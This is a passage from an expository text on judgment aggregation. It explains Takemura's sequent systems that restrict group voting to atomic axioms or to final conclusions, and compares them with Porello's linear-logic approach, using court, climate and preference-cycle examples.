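| 2 | ⊢₁₂₃ q | vote on an axiom |
| 3 | ⊢₁₂₃ p∧q | conjunction on the right, from 1 and 2 |

The court finds the defendant liable, as it does under the premise-based procedure. One can no longer derive p∧q ⊢₂₃, because p ⊢₃ and q ⊢₂ are not axioms of this system. The votes determine whether each atomic proposition is true or false, which fixes one row of the truth table. The group accepts whatever is true in that row, so the results are always consistent and complete.

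The minority's opinions have to be dropped, as Takemura shows with an example from Klaus Nehring. It follows the pattern of the workers and the pay sacrifice, with each of three judges rejecting a different one of the premises p, q and s. The votes give ⊢₁₂₃ (p∧q)∧s. If the minority's axioms were kept, merging them would also give (p∧q)∧s ⊢₁₂₃, a contradiction. Dropping them prevents this, but the group still accepts a conclusion that all its members reject.

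The results also depend on which propositions are atomic. In Takemura's main example, p is "carbon dioxide emissions are above the threshold", q is "there will be global warming", and p→q is "if carbon dioxide emissions are above the threshold, there will be global warming".

| | p | p→q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Person 2 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Person 3 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
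| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Voting only on the axioms | accepts | rejects | rejects |

In this system, q counts as an axiom because it contains no connectives, so the group votes on q directly and rejects it. The group then has to reject p→q, although two of the three members accept it. Most people would instead call p and p→q the premises here and q the conclusion, and a group that votes on those premises accepts q.

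Something similar happens to the court if "the defendant is liable" is an atomic proposition r. Majorities of the judges vote for p, for q and against r, so the court must reject the doctrine r↔(p∧q), which all three judges accept. The restriction therefore reproduces the premise-based verdict only if the verdict is written as p∧q. Hakli and Negri suggest letting the group choose its premises, which would be more flexible but would require some guarantee that every combination of answers to them is consistent.

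### Voting only on the conclusion

In Takemura's other restricted system, the judges reason before they vote. A proof starts from their individual opinions and uses the logic with groups. If it ends with ⊢_A φ and A is a majority, the group accepts φ, and no rule may be applied after this vote.

| Proposition | Largest group for which one can prove it | The court |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1 and 2 | accepts |
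| q | 1 and 3 | accepts |
| p∧q | 1 | does not accept |
| ¬(p∧q) | 2 and 3 | accepts |

The defendant is not liable, as under the conclusion-based procedure. The court also accepts p and q, unlike in the usual form of that procedure, so its judgments are the original inconsistent set. This happens because, in the logic with groups, the largest group for which one can prove φ consists of everybody who accepts φ. Voting on conclusions is therefore the same as majority voting on each proposition separately.

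Takemura calls these results consistent in the special sense that the court never accepts both φ and ¬φ, and one cannot derive ⊢₁₂₃. Reaching a contradiction would require combining the court's judgments on p and q, which the ban on further steps prevents. Takemura notes that the results may be inconsistent in classical logic. The system is therefore "a kind of non-classical logic", and Takemura leaves open which known logic, if any, it corresponds to. The proposal resembles Endriss's separation of what members must satisfy from what the group must satisfy, because each judge must be classically consistent but the court need not be.

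The system's modest advantage over counting votes is that each accepted proposition comes with a proof showing which members accept it and how it follows from their opinions. For ¬(p∧q), the proof shows that judges 2 and 3 accept it for different reasons. A court could publish such a proof to explain its verdict, but it could not use the result as a premise in its next case without breaking the rule that a vote must be the last step in a proof.

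### Votes as steps and votes as axioms

Takemura's two restrictions and Porello's calculus place the vote at different points in the reasoning:

| | What one can start from | What one may infer after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Voting only on the axioms | majority opinions on atomic propositions | whatever follows classically |
| Voting only on the conclusion | individual opinions on atomic propositions | nothing |
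| Votes as axioms in linear logic | majority opinions on any proposition, with the coalition as a premise | whatever follows in linear logic |

Takemura objects that Porello's sequents mix two kinds of thing, people on the left and propositions on the right, and that an index avoids this. The index makes it easier to see how groups combine, since the rules state intersections and unions explicitly. But Porello's notation keeps a coalition on the left of ⊢ through the rest of the proof, so one can still see after the vote whether p and q had the same supporters. Takemura's voting rule loses this information because it replaces the coalition with the whole group.

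More importantly, Porello can take {2,3} ⊢ ¬(p∧q) directly from the ballots, whereas Takemura derives the corresponding judgment from opinions on p and q. Takemura needs this restriction to atomic propositions because cut elimination generally fails when axioms contain compound propositions. The restriction also makes the proofs more informative, but it requires members' opinions on atomic propositions to determine all their other opinions, so members can disagree about a compound proposition only if they disagree about its parts.

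That requirement suits p∧q but not preferences, as the voters Ann, Bob and Chloé from the first section illustrate. The comparisons a≻b, b≻c and a≻c are all atomic. If the group votes only on the axioms, it accepts the first two and rejects the third, and since propositional logic does not contain transitivity, the resulting cycle counts as consistent. One could add transitivity as a further axiom that everyone accepts:

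a≻b, b≻c ⊢_N a≻c.

Two cuts with the votes for a≻b and b≻c then give ⊢_N a≻c. But the vote against a≻c is the axiom a≻c ⊢_N, so a third cut gives ⊢_N, which is a contradiction. Voting only on the conclusion avoids the contradiction, but the group then accepts transitivity and every comparison in the cycle without being allowed to infer anything from them.
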